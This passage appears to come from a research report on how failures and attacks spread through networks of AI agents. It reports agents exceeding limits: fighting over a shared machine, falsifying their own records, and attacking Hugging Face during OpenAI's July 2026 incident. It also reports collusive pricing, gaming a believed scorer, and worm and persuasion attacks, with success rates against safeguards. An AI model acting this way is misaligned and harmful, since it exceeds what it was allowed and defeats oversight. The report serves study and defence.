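Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this position have a reason to undercut each other until there is hardly any profit left. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

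The market failed because the sellers coordinated very well and buyers lost the benefit of competition. Identical models might also have chosen similar prices without seeing each other's, but the board let them match prices exactly. The board is therefore a link in the communication graph, and banning private messages doesn't remove it.

Acting alike doesn't always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Agents playing this game could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

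### Sharing code and evidence

Agents that don't depend on each other's work are easier to coordinate. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 software projects, a task in which one agent missing a bug didn't spoil another's search. A swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately, with about a quarter as many tokens, found 21. Only 12 were found by both groups, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were in areas that the separate agents hadn't been told to search.

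Building a game was harder, because the pieces had to fit together. Anthropic let swarms of 10 to 80 agents work for 12 hours on an online fantasy game. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 swarms proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. These were coordination failures, which are apparently harder to see when the agents in a swarm hardly work together.

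Two further experiments tested how agents use what others tell them. In one, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to detect the lies by comparing them. As that scout lied more, accuracy in a route-choosing task stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 and fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. A wrong decision here is the first step in a cascade, because the agent has adopted a false claim.

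The other experiment had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

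The misleading shared facts are a common cause, since they would push each agent towards the wrong option before anyone spoke. The agents then failed to correct the mistake in discussion, and talking may have made it worse if some gave up their doubts to join the majority. A vote before the discussion would show how much the shared facts and the discussion each contributed.

An agent that distrusts its colleagues will resist a lying scout, but it may also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. The lamp company would therefore do better to tell the ordering agent which claims to check, and against what, than to tell it to be more sceptical.

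### Three instructions for one codebase

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model tested, agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with each other's work, locked each other out, and disguised some of their own programs. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict.

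This is a coordination failure that turns into a cascade. The seed fault is the set of incompatible instructions, and no agent needs to adopt a false claim. Once one agent interferes, the others have a reason to retaliate, and each retaliation provokes the next, until a conflict over a file becomes one over control of the machine.

The 98% is not entirely reassuring, because in some Mythos 5 trials one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Agents could also reach a truce without following everyone's instructions. In several trials, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' requests. If two departments gave the lamp company's agents conflicting orders, the company would probably want the agents to stop and ask a person,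 as some agents in Anthropic's trials did.

### Fifteen ways for a group to fail

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a wider range of situations with smaller experiments. (This is a different Huang from the one who made one agent in each team faulty.) They built 15 scenarios, ran each several times, and grouped them mainly by whether the trouble comes from incentives, group reasoning or a lack of ways to adapt. The last column of the table below instead sorts them by how the failure arises.

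| Scenario | Result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers compete on price | Prices rose or stayed high in 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs, under three sets of instructions | Coordination |
| Three agents share a processor and can move each other up the queue | One agent helped the same ally in 4 of 6 runs | Coordination |
| Three agents divide three necessary jobs | All 3 runs failed when two jobs paid badly | Coordination |
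| One drone tells another the value of targets | 72 of 128 reported values were false | Cascade with one link |
| A supplier bargains with a buyer | A supplier that knew the buyer's limit took up to 68% of the gains | Coordination, when talks collapsed |
| Ten agents advise on a popular but false news story | The final verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs | Common cause, then cascade |
| Five agents treat a patient, and one is a mistaken senior doctor | The plan was wrong in 0 of 10 runs, or 10 of 10 if other agents read that the doctor was "highly experienced" | Cascade |
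| Three agents with conflicting customs plan a festival | 1 of 3 runs reached the target for agreement, or 3 of 3 with a mediator | Coordination |
| A trading team with a rigid strategy receives bad news | 1 of 12 runs changed course early | Common cause |
| A team receives an ambiguous request | No team asked for clarification, though the model alone did | Cascade |
| A manager divides a report among three workers | All 18 runs had some duplicated work | Coordination |
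| A packer waits for a slower picker | The packer took over picking in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0 of 10 with GPT-4o-mini | Coordination, if it is a failure |
| Five services request shared computing power | They requested too much under all three sets of instructions | Coordination, through overload |
| Two agents try to pass a hidden number past a monitor | 0 of 10 runs succeeded | None |
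| Three agents turn a technical report into an advert | Average distortion was 5.7 to 7.3 out of 10 | Cascade |

The medical scenario has the clearest result. In all 20 runs, the same doctor was mistaken and another agent had already proposed the right treatment. The runs differed only in whether the agents that checked and summarised the plan read that the doctor was highly experienced. All ten wrong plans came from runs where they did, which would happen about once in 185,000 times if the wrong plans were scattered at random. The result agrees with the planted-error experiments of Xie and colleagues, in which how a claim was presented could matter more than the framework.

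Other differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The sellers colluded in none of the five runs under one set of instructions and in three of five under another. If three collusive runs were distributed at random among those ten, all three would fall in the second set about one time in 12. Ten failed attempts to hide a number are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and that experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

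In the computing scenario, the allocation rule can turn ordinary over-requesting into a collapse. Five services share 20 units of computing power. If they request more than that in total, each receives its request multiplied by (20/total)². If each requests 4 units, each gets 4. If each requests 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 8 × (20/40)² = 2. Telling the services to put the whole system first reduced the problem but didn't end it.

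In the news scenario, most agents relied on popular sources that repeated the false story, so their errors had a common cause even before the summarising agent adopted the story. A related experiment suggests that such an agent may follow the majority more than the evidence. A moderator that initially disagreed with the majority switched sides in three of four runs when the majority was right, and in all four when it was wrong.

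The advertising scenario resembles the article-rewriting test of Hammond and colleagues but also shows what changed. Of the 61 distortions the researchers counted, 32 were omissions, such as leaving out a limit on where a product is waterproof, and only two were inventions. A tester who tracked one false claim from agent to agent would miss the omissions, because they leave no false sentence to find.

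Some of the scenarios label behaviour as failure too readily. In one version of the trading scenario, the user ordered the team never to sell "no matter what happens". Selling might have saved the money, but it would have meant disobeying an explicit order. All three trading agents saw that order, so it could explain their shared reluctance to sell without any spread between them. The packer that helped the slower picker had no instruction against doing so, and many warehouse managers would welcome the help.

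### Making a run repeatable

*RISKLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of experiment into a toolkit. One settings file specifies the agents, their task, the environment, the communication graph, the order in which agents speak, the number of repeats and the failures to look for. Another researcher can run the same file, or change one line and compare the results. For example, the lamp company could cut the link between two agents in round five and change nothing else.

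At each step, RiskLab records which agent acted, what it saw, what it wrote and did, what reward it received, and the state of the environment. It then scores task performance and risk separately, so a team of pricing agents can get the top task score for profit and still trigger the collusion detector.

RiskLab's collusion score is 0.4 times a measure of how far prices are above cost, plus 0.3 times a measure of how fast they rise, plus 0.3 times the share of rounds with high prices. Suppose a product costs 10 to make and sellers charge 15 in every round. RiskLab divides the average margin of 5 by 50, so the first part is 0.1. The price never rises, so the second part is 0, and every round counts as high, so the third is 1. The score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.34. Sellers that charged the maximum of 100 in every round would score only 0.7, again because their price never rises.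 The score is useful for comparing similar runs, but it doesn't measure how much customers lose.

Running the same file again repeats the conditions but not the agents' exact words. The four built-in detectors cover collusion, misreporting, deadlock and refusal to change course. None tracks a false claim through a whole team, so a company interested in cascades would have to add its own detector. RiskLab's demonstrations don't independently confirm the 15-scenario study, because the two papers share several authors and their misreporting rates are identical in all eight experiments.

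### Copies of one model and mixed populations

Most of these simulations filled each group with copies of one model, which makes it hard to tell whether the agents learnt a behaviour from each other or would have shown it anyway. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 100% of Llama agents and 95% of Nova agents fell into the same cooperative type in a game about using a resource, while people vary much more. The researchers did not vary the agents' personalities, so different instructions might have produced more variety.

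*Redundancy Is Not Independence* offers a good way to separate the effects of interaction from those of the model and setup. Groups of 25 agents with different personas discussed contested topics for ten rounds. For every group run, the same agents also ran alone, each seeing only its own earlier replies. Any variety lost in the solo runs comes from the model and setup, and any further loss in the group comes from interaction. The groups lost more variety than the solo runs, and in 53 group runs every agent that took a side ended on the same one. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), but the comparison would work just as well with larger ones.

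A simulation in which every agent runs on the same model can't show which model's agents get the most attention from others. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulations of a social network that mixed up to four models. In the runs with two or three models, agents running on gpt-oss-20b received about 1.42 times their fair share of comments. With two models, an agent's model explained 10% of the differences in comments per post, and its persona explained 9%. With four models, those figures were 32% and 6%.

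In a mixed population, one model's agents could therefore become hubs without anyone designing them to be. However, comments don't necessarily show adoption, since an agent may reply to a post to disagree with it. The networks also grew from 20 agents to 40 as the researchers added models, so network size may account for some of the increase.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. Its results are more directly useful to a company that runs many copies of the same agent, because they show what happens when every agent wants the same slot at once. Agents in a marketplace may not all rush to the same queue, but mixing different agents doesn't necessarily make the marketplace safe, since varied thresholds made large cascades easier to start in Watts's model.

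In the trials with truces, each Mythos 5 agent was dealing with two copies of itself, which were likely to recognise an offer of peace and answer it in the same way. It is not known what a Mythos 5 agent would do if it faced an Opus 4.6 agent that kept fighting. It might stand down and lose its work, or it might use force.

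## Adversarial tests on networks of agents

An adversarial simulation adds an attacker to the group of agents. Suppose the lamp company hires testers to make its payment agent pay a fake invoice. This goal determines what counts as a success. A budget limits how many messages the testers can send, how many accounts they can open and how long they can keep trying. They may know which agent makes payments, or they may have to find out. They could start by emailing the forecasting agent, which is two steps away from the payment agent. They may also be able to change tactics when an agent refuses.

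An attack's success rate means little without the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. If one attempt works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50).

The attacker can be a script, a person or another agent. A script sends the same messages every time, so the company can repeat the test after fixing a weakness, but it doesn't react when an agent refuses. Human testers, known as a red team, can react and find weaknesses that nobody thought to script, but they are slow and each session is different. An attacking agent can adapt and still run thousands of times, provided its model doesn't refuse the task. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used Kimi K2.5 to write messages designed to spread from agent to agent, because Claude models refused.

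### A live platform with over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a human-led test on a platform that was already running inside the company. More than 100 agents ran on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, and each acted for a human owner. They posted in a forum, sent private messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents had weeks of shared history before the test. The platform had some safeguards, including a 30-minute wait between posts and restrictions on agents with bad reputations.

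In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent, asking for its owner's private wallet data and telling the agent to pass the request on. All six agents complied. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made more than 100 model calls at their owners' expense.

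Each agent passed the message to one other, so the branching ratio was about 1 and the message circulated without multiplying. A single refusal could have ended it. If agents complied only 61% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of six successes in a row (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05), although the extra laps suggest the true rate was higher. If each agent had contacted two others, one refusal would have been much less likely to stop the message.

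A tester could reproduce part of the attack on a single agent by sending it the same message and checking whether it discloses the data and tries to forward the request. Only the loop and the resulting bill require a network, so Microsoft Research slightly overstates the case when it writes that testers can't reproduce any of its attacks on isolated agents.

In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation that a second agent was behaving suspiciously and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, so the total makes participation look broader than it was.

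Asking other agents for confirmation didn't reliably protect agents from attack. The attacker set up three accounts that vouched for each other, and many of the agents they contacted gave away private information. One added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. As with checkers that miss the same errors, the confirmations weren't independent, so three from one attacker were worth no more than one. Some agents recognised this and refused.

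The attacker also obtained a person's medical details without contacting that person's agent. An intermediary agent rewrote the attacker's short request as a friendly questionnaire and asked for the details itself. A search of the later messages for the attacker's name or wording would have found nothing.

### A defence that spread

A few agents on the platform became more careful without being specifically told to. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

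So popular posts helped to spread both the false accusation and the defence. It is less clear how much the defence achieved, because Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much less often the attacks succeeded afterwards and describes no comparison platform without the privacy post. Agents might have refused partly because they had already seen similar attacks discussed. A run without the post would help to separate this from the post's effect.

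Security warnings also carry a risk, because the false accusation took the form of one. An agent that learns to take such warnings seriously may be better at resisting a worm but also quicker to join the next pile-on. Microsoft Research recommends safeguards that don't depend on agents' judgement, such as limits on how many times a message can be forwarded, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and records of where information came from.

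### What one success proves

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave human attackers more freedom. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had email accounts, lasting memories and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents eleven case studies. It reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another and that agents shared libellous material with each other.

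The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools. The experiment let several users share an agent and gave untrusted people direct access to its channels, which both go against OpenClaw's security advice. People also started most of the agents' actions. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when strangers can talk to a company's agents than to what the agents would do if left alone.

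Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that vulnerabilities exist, and did not try to estimate failure rates. One success is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, such as a tester getting the payment agent to pay a fake invoice.

A successful test attack doesn't show how often the loss would happen in practice, because that also depends on how often people attack and how closely the test resembles the real system. Suppose the fake invoice works in 60% of tests. The lamp company would expect about one loss a year if attackers tried twice a year, and 600 if they tried a thousand times. The company can't learn from testing its agents how many attempts to expect. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because even if twenty researchers find no way in, someone with more time or different methods might.

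### Messages that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a message could spread among language models much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, if it got each agent to repeat it to the next. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. The message reached everyone in about 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50, so a town five times as large took little more than twice as long. This would be expected if each infected agent keeps infecting others until few uninfected agents remain.

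Each agent recalled only a few memories at a time, so the message spread through the whole town only if it ranked highly among the agents' memories. Otherwise, it died out after about three turns. Labelling messages as coming from another agent lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%, but adding a second kind of marking stopped every attack. The models are now very old, so the paper is mainly useful as history.

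In *AgentWorm* (originally called ClawWorm), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on software that people use, rather than on simulated towns. They ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, with five different models. An attack counted as successful only if the target agent saved the attacker's message in its configuration file, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the message to another agent. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

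That 63% is an average over tests that gave equal weight to every model, route and type of command, whereas a real population would have a different mix. The success rate depended heavily on the route. It was 82% when the attack travelled in an add-on package that agents could install, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

The trials also measured how much repeated attempts helped the attacker. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54% of the time, and allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate to 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 90%. With GLM-5, the rate rose from 48% to only 56%, compared with the 86% expected from independent attempts. So some combinations of model and attack kept failing on repeated attempts, a pattern that makes the β–δ model overestimate spread.

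However, the agents did not recover unless a person stepped in. In another 90 trials, the message was still in the configuration file after five restarts every time. Without intervention, the recovery rate δ in the β–δ model was therefore zero.

Zhang and colleagues then tested four of the models with OpenClaw's own safeguards enabled. One restricts which commands an agent can run. The other is a sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary space that the system deletes afterwards. The table shows how often each stage of the attack worked.

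| Safeguard | Agent saved the message | Agent ran the command | Agent passed the message on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands reduced the official success rate to zero, because a trial counted as a success only if the command ran. But the message still spread almost as well as before. A company that watched only for harmful commands would think it had stopped the worm, while its agents kept infecting others that might lack the restriction. The sandbox did stop the worm, because it kept the agent's changes to its configuration from reaching the real file. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 published configurations from real use, 14 of them active, and none had the sandbox turned on, though configurations that people choose to publish may not be typical.

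Zhang and colleagues project that the worm would level off at 95% to 97% of a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents if their owners cleaned up 5% of infections per round. Nobody has observed an outbreak of that size. The projection assumes that every infected agent meets five others per round, and that each meeting spreads the worm at the success rate from the trials, in which the attacker could make three attempts of up to eight turns each. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real outbreak would be slower, since channels are full of other messages and people might notice.

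### Ideas that spread by persuasion

An attacker may want to change what agents care about, not only make them run a command. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to hold a belief and spread it. Another agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly argued for the belief.

Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. A passion for whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which started planning software to translate whale calls. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents did not adopt it. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

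The second setting tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a message survived only if the agent wrote it to a file. Carriers that saved the message in the file containing their standing instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would bring the branching ratio above 1. Carriers that saved it elsewhere infected 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it after their history was cleared, and would need about six meetings each.

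Beliefs often changed as agents reworded them. In one chain, a message about the dominance of the United States became one about the agents' dependence on Linux. The altered version spread about as well as the original.

The defences worked far better here than in the worm trials. One paragraph in an agent's standing instructions, warning about ideas that try to spread themselves, made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new messages to defeat the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded carriers to delete the message. On a copy of a social network, the same search produced no message that spread by persuasion alone, because agents trusted posts less and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They point out that an attacker often doesn't need the message to spread, since compromising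 one agent in a team can be enough to reach the machine they all use.

### Hidden preferences

Warning agents about suspicious ideas may not help if the messages contain none. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied subliminal spread, in which unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal after reading that it loves the number 613. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and to pass this on along a chain. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent to name its favourite.

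The effect weakened along the chain but didn't vanish. The number with the strongest effect made the first agent 1,386 times as likely as usual to name the lion, and the last agent 9.4 times as likely. These multiples are large because the usual rate was at most about 0.07%, given that no agent can name the lion more than 100% of the time. The last agent's rate was therefore below 0.7%. Random numbers also changed the agents' answers, and compared with them, the effect was still statistically clear at the end of the chain for only three of the ten animals tested.

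The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents less truthful. With three agents in a chain, the last one answered 73.8% of questions correctly after conversations about "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after conversations about "truthful" ones. Without such a conversation, the model scored 78.7%. Talking about even a "truthful" number therefore lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, roughly ten times the further 0.4 points lost to the hidden signal in "deceitful" ones.

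This attack is weak for now. It should also be less effective against a team of mixed models, because a number that one model associates with lions may have no such association in another. But Anderson points out that subliminal associations would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion. For example, a lamp company could search its agents' messages for talk of AI supremacy, but it would have no reason to search for the number 613.

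Agents can also pick up bad behaviour that nobody tried to spread. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with ordinary instructions showed more anti-social traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about warnings. A short warning nearly eliminated the spread in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried three warnings, and the strongest only cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. Attacks through add-on packages explain part of the difference, since half of them still worked. But attacks through direct messages, the route closest to the one Papadopoulos and colleagues used, also still succeeded 35% of the time.

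The two sets of trials used different models and different warnings. One warning described self-spreading ideas in general, while the other told agents not to change their configuration files at a stranger's request. In the worm trials, the attacker's message also often ended up in the same file as the warning. The models then tended to treat both as equally authoritative and follow whichever gave more concrete steps. A company therefore can't assume that a warning that worked on someone else's agents will work on its own.

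Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how accurately agents copy what they pass on. A link or an add-on package stays the same however many agents forward it, and in the worm trials these travelled more than four hops on average, out of a possible five. Direct messages averaged three hops because agents paraphrased them, which made the instructions vaguer. A subliminal preference has no fixed text to copy, and it faded at almost every step.

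The studies also count different things. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its memory file contained arguments for the belief, so an agent that names the lion slightly more often than usual would not qualify. An agent that fails to run the worm's command can still be a carrier.

Stronger defences can also make agents ignore genuine requests from other agents on their team. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues studied this trade-off between security and collaboration in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using simulations where an attacker compromises one agent in a team.

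### Attacks on institutions

The attacks described so far target agents, but an attacker can also target the procedure a group uses to make decisions. One proposal for system-level evaluations is to test whether procedures such as elections, peer review and fact-checking still work when some participants try to sabotage them. Agents would act as the voters or reviewers, and the test would measure the quality of the group's decisions.

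A minority of saboteurs can change a group's decision. Suppose ten agents vote on an investment and three are saboteurs. If the seven honest agents split five to two in favour of the better option, the saboteurs can force a tie by voting for the worse one. If they also persuade one of the five to switch, the worse option wins.

In a preliminary experiment, ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds. They decided by direct votes, through elected representatives, or by votes they could delegate to others. The share of saboteurs ranged from none to 90%, and the voting systems broke down only when that share was very high. This is weak evidence that the systems were robust, because the saboteurs kept drifting into cooperation despite their instructions. A group assigned five saboteurs may have had far fewer who were trying to cause harm. Testers therefore have to check the attackers'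 behaviour separately to tell whether a system passed because it was strong or because the attackers were weak.

The false accusation in Microsoft Research's test is a more convincing example of an attack on an institution, because the platform's votes, which were meant to help agents judge what to trust, promoted the accusation and buried the objection to it.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a later experiment on a simulated hiring panel. The researchers used instructions to give one agent stereotyped views for two rounds, then removed those instructions. By then the bias had spread to the rest of the panel, and it persisted, even though a panel should dilute any one member's prejudice. If an attacker biased one of the lamp company's three forecasting agents, replacing that agent might therefore not be enough, because the other two could pass the bias on to its replacement.

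## Cascades observed in real systems

In the tests described so far, researchers planted an error, acted as an attacker or built a simulated town. They have also studied teams of agents that failed without such intervention, mostly on benchmark tasks. In July 2026, behaviour spread among hundreds of OpenAI's agents in an incident that investigators later reconstructed in unusual detail.

### Collections of failed runs

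A trace is the time-ordered record of agents' messages, tool calls and memory changes in one run. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. With six expert annotators, they drew up a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Some are faults in a system's design, such as agents disobeying the task's specification or repeating steps. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input, and the rest concern checking, as when a team approves a wrong result. The lamp order would probably count as a checking failure, since two agents let the figure of 4,000 through.

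A language model then applied the list to the traces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which describes a version with 1,242 traces, reports a kappa of 0.77 between the model and human experts. Kappa is 0 if two annotators agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree. If both annotators find a failure mode in 20% of traces, they would agree on 68% of traces by chance, and a kappa of 0.77 means they agree on about 93%.

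These labels record only whether a failure mode was present in a trace, so they aren't enough to identify a cascade. If a trace contains both a disobeyed instruction and a bad check, the check may have missed the disobedience, or it may have concerned something else.

MAST's percentages add up to about 100 because they are shares of the failures found, not failure rates. A team that fails in 1 run out of 100 could have the same percentages as a team that fails in 60. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the tasks came from benchmarks, and Cemri and colleagues left out closed commercial systems because they couldn't get the traces. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a purchasing team running on a current model would fail at a real company.

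*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition probably wasn't the main reason runs failed. Incorrect checking was a better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, but with GPT-OSS-120B it appeared in half of the successful runs.

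The clearest evidence of agents misleading each other comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked on a problem over several rounds. Most of the failures came from how the agents corrected mistakes or reached a decision, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers.

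However, a collection of failed runs can't show whether discussion does more harm than good. Suppose that after discussion, 100 teams switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and 40 switch from the right answer to a wrong one. A researcher who collects only failed runs will see the 40 teams but none of the 100.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from teams of agents that made forecasts. In the first, which shows the reuse of a false claim, later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they had received had any substance. In the second, which shows the imitation of peers, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Nobody had planted an error in either case.

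*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes don't arise when each agent keeps a private context, as the lamp company's and the supplier's agents would. Such teams can also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, for example because one agent never discovers what another can do.

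Finding the cause of a failure is harder than labelling it. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), failed runs often finish without an error message, and language models judging the same run can disagree about what went wrong. The best method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) identifies the responsible agent with an average accuracy only somewhat above 50%.

### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, so a communication graph based on the design would have had no arrows between them. But many agents shared access to an internal store of software packages, and some began leaving messages for each other there. Hundreds of the agents went on to intrude on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models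 and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how the agents influenced each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

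The board started with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. After three hours, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours, 76 had. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when further batches of agents started, so the growth didn't come only from one agent attracting the next.

Some habits that seemed to spread on the board were separate inventions. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too crowded. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came roughly eight hours after that, when an agent inspected someone else's mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. A chart of mailbox numbers would have suggested the idea had been spreading since 9 July. METR could tell copying from reinvention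 because it could read the agents' reasoning.

At least three agents seem to have discovered a version of a technique for falsifying parts of their own records, but it did not spread until another agent posted ready-to-use code. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had used it.

### A false belief and a popular attack

A shared false belief shaped much of what the agents did. They thought the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours and, as far as METR understands, could have submitted them. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the supposed check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the check worked.

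The belief was partly a common-cause failure, because it came from the published paper on ExploitGym, which many agents could read for themselves. But agents also passed it to one another. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder gave it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer then became a hub, organising hundreds of agents to find ways around the supposed check. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

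Other false beliefs didn't last as long. One agent predicted, on very little evidence, when the agents' computing environments would next reset, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. An early theory that memory shortages caused the resets lost support as agents reported counterexamples. Agents could observe resets, but each one shut down after submitting its answer, so it couldn't tell the others that the strict check didn't exist. The recovery rate δ therefore depended heavily on whether agents could test the claim.

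On the morning of 11 July, one agent reported a first success in attacking Hugging Face, and another reproduced it. Participation in the attack among agents on the board then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers. METR didn't check the labels closely, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined to get information they thought the attack would provide, not because another agent had told them to. They wanted that information mostly because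 of the false belief about the scorer.

Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent apparently dropped it. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### The channel comes back

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the message boards back to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own.

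Agents were still exchanging messages this way in late June. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating through a new message board in the store. That evening, an agent that didn't know about this board set up another, which 1,200 agents would use.

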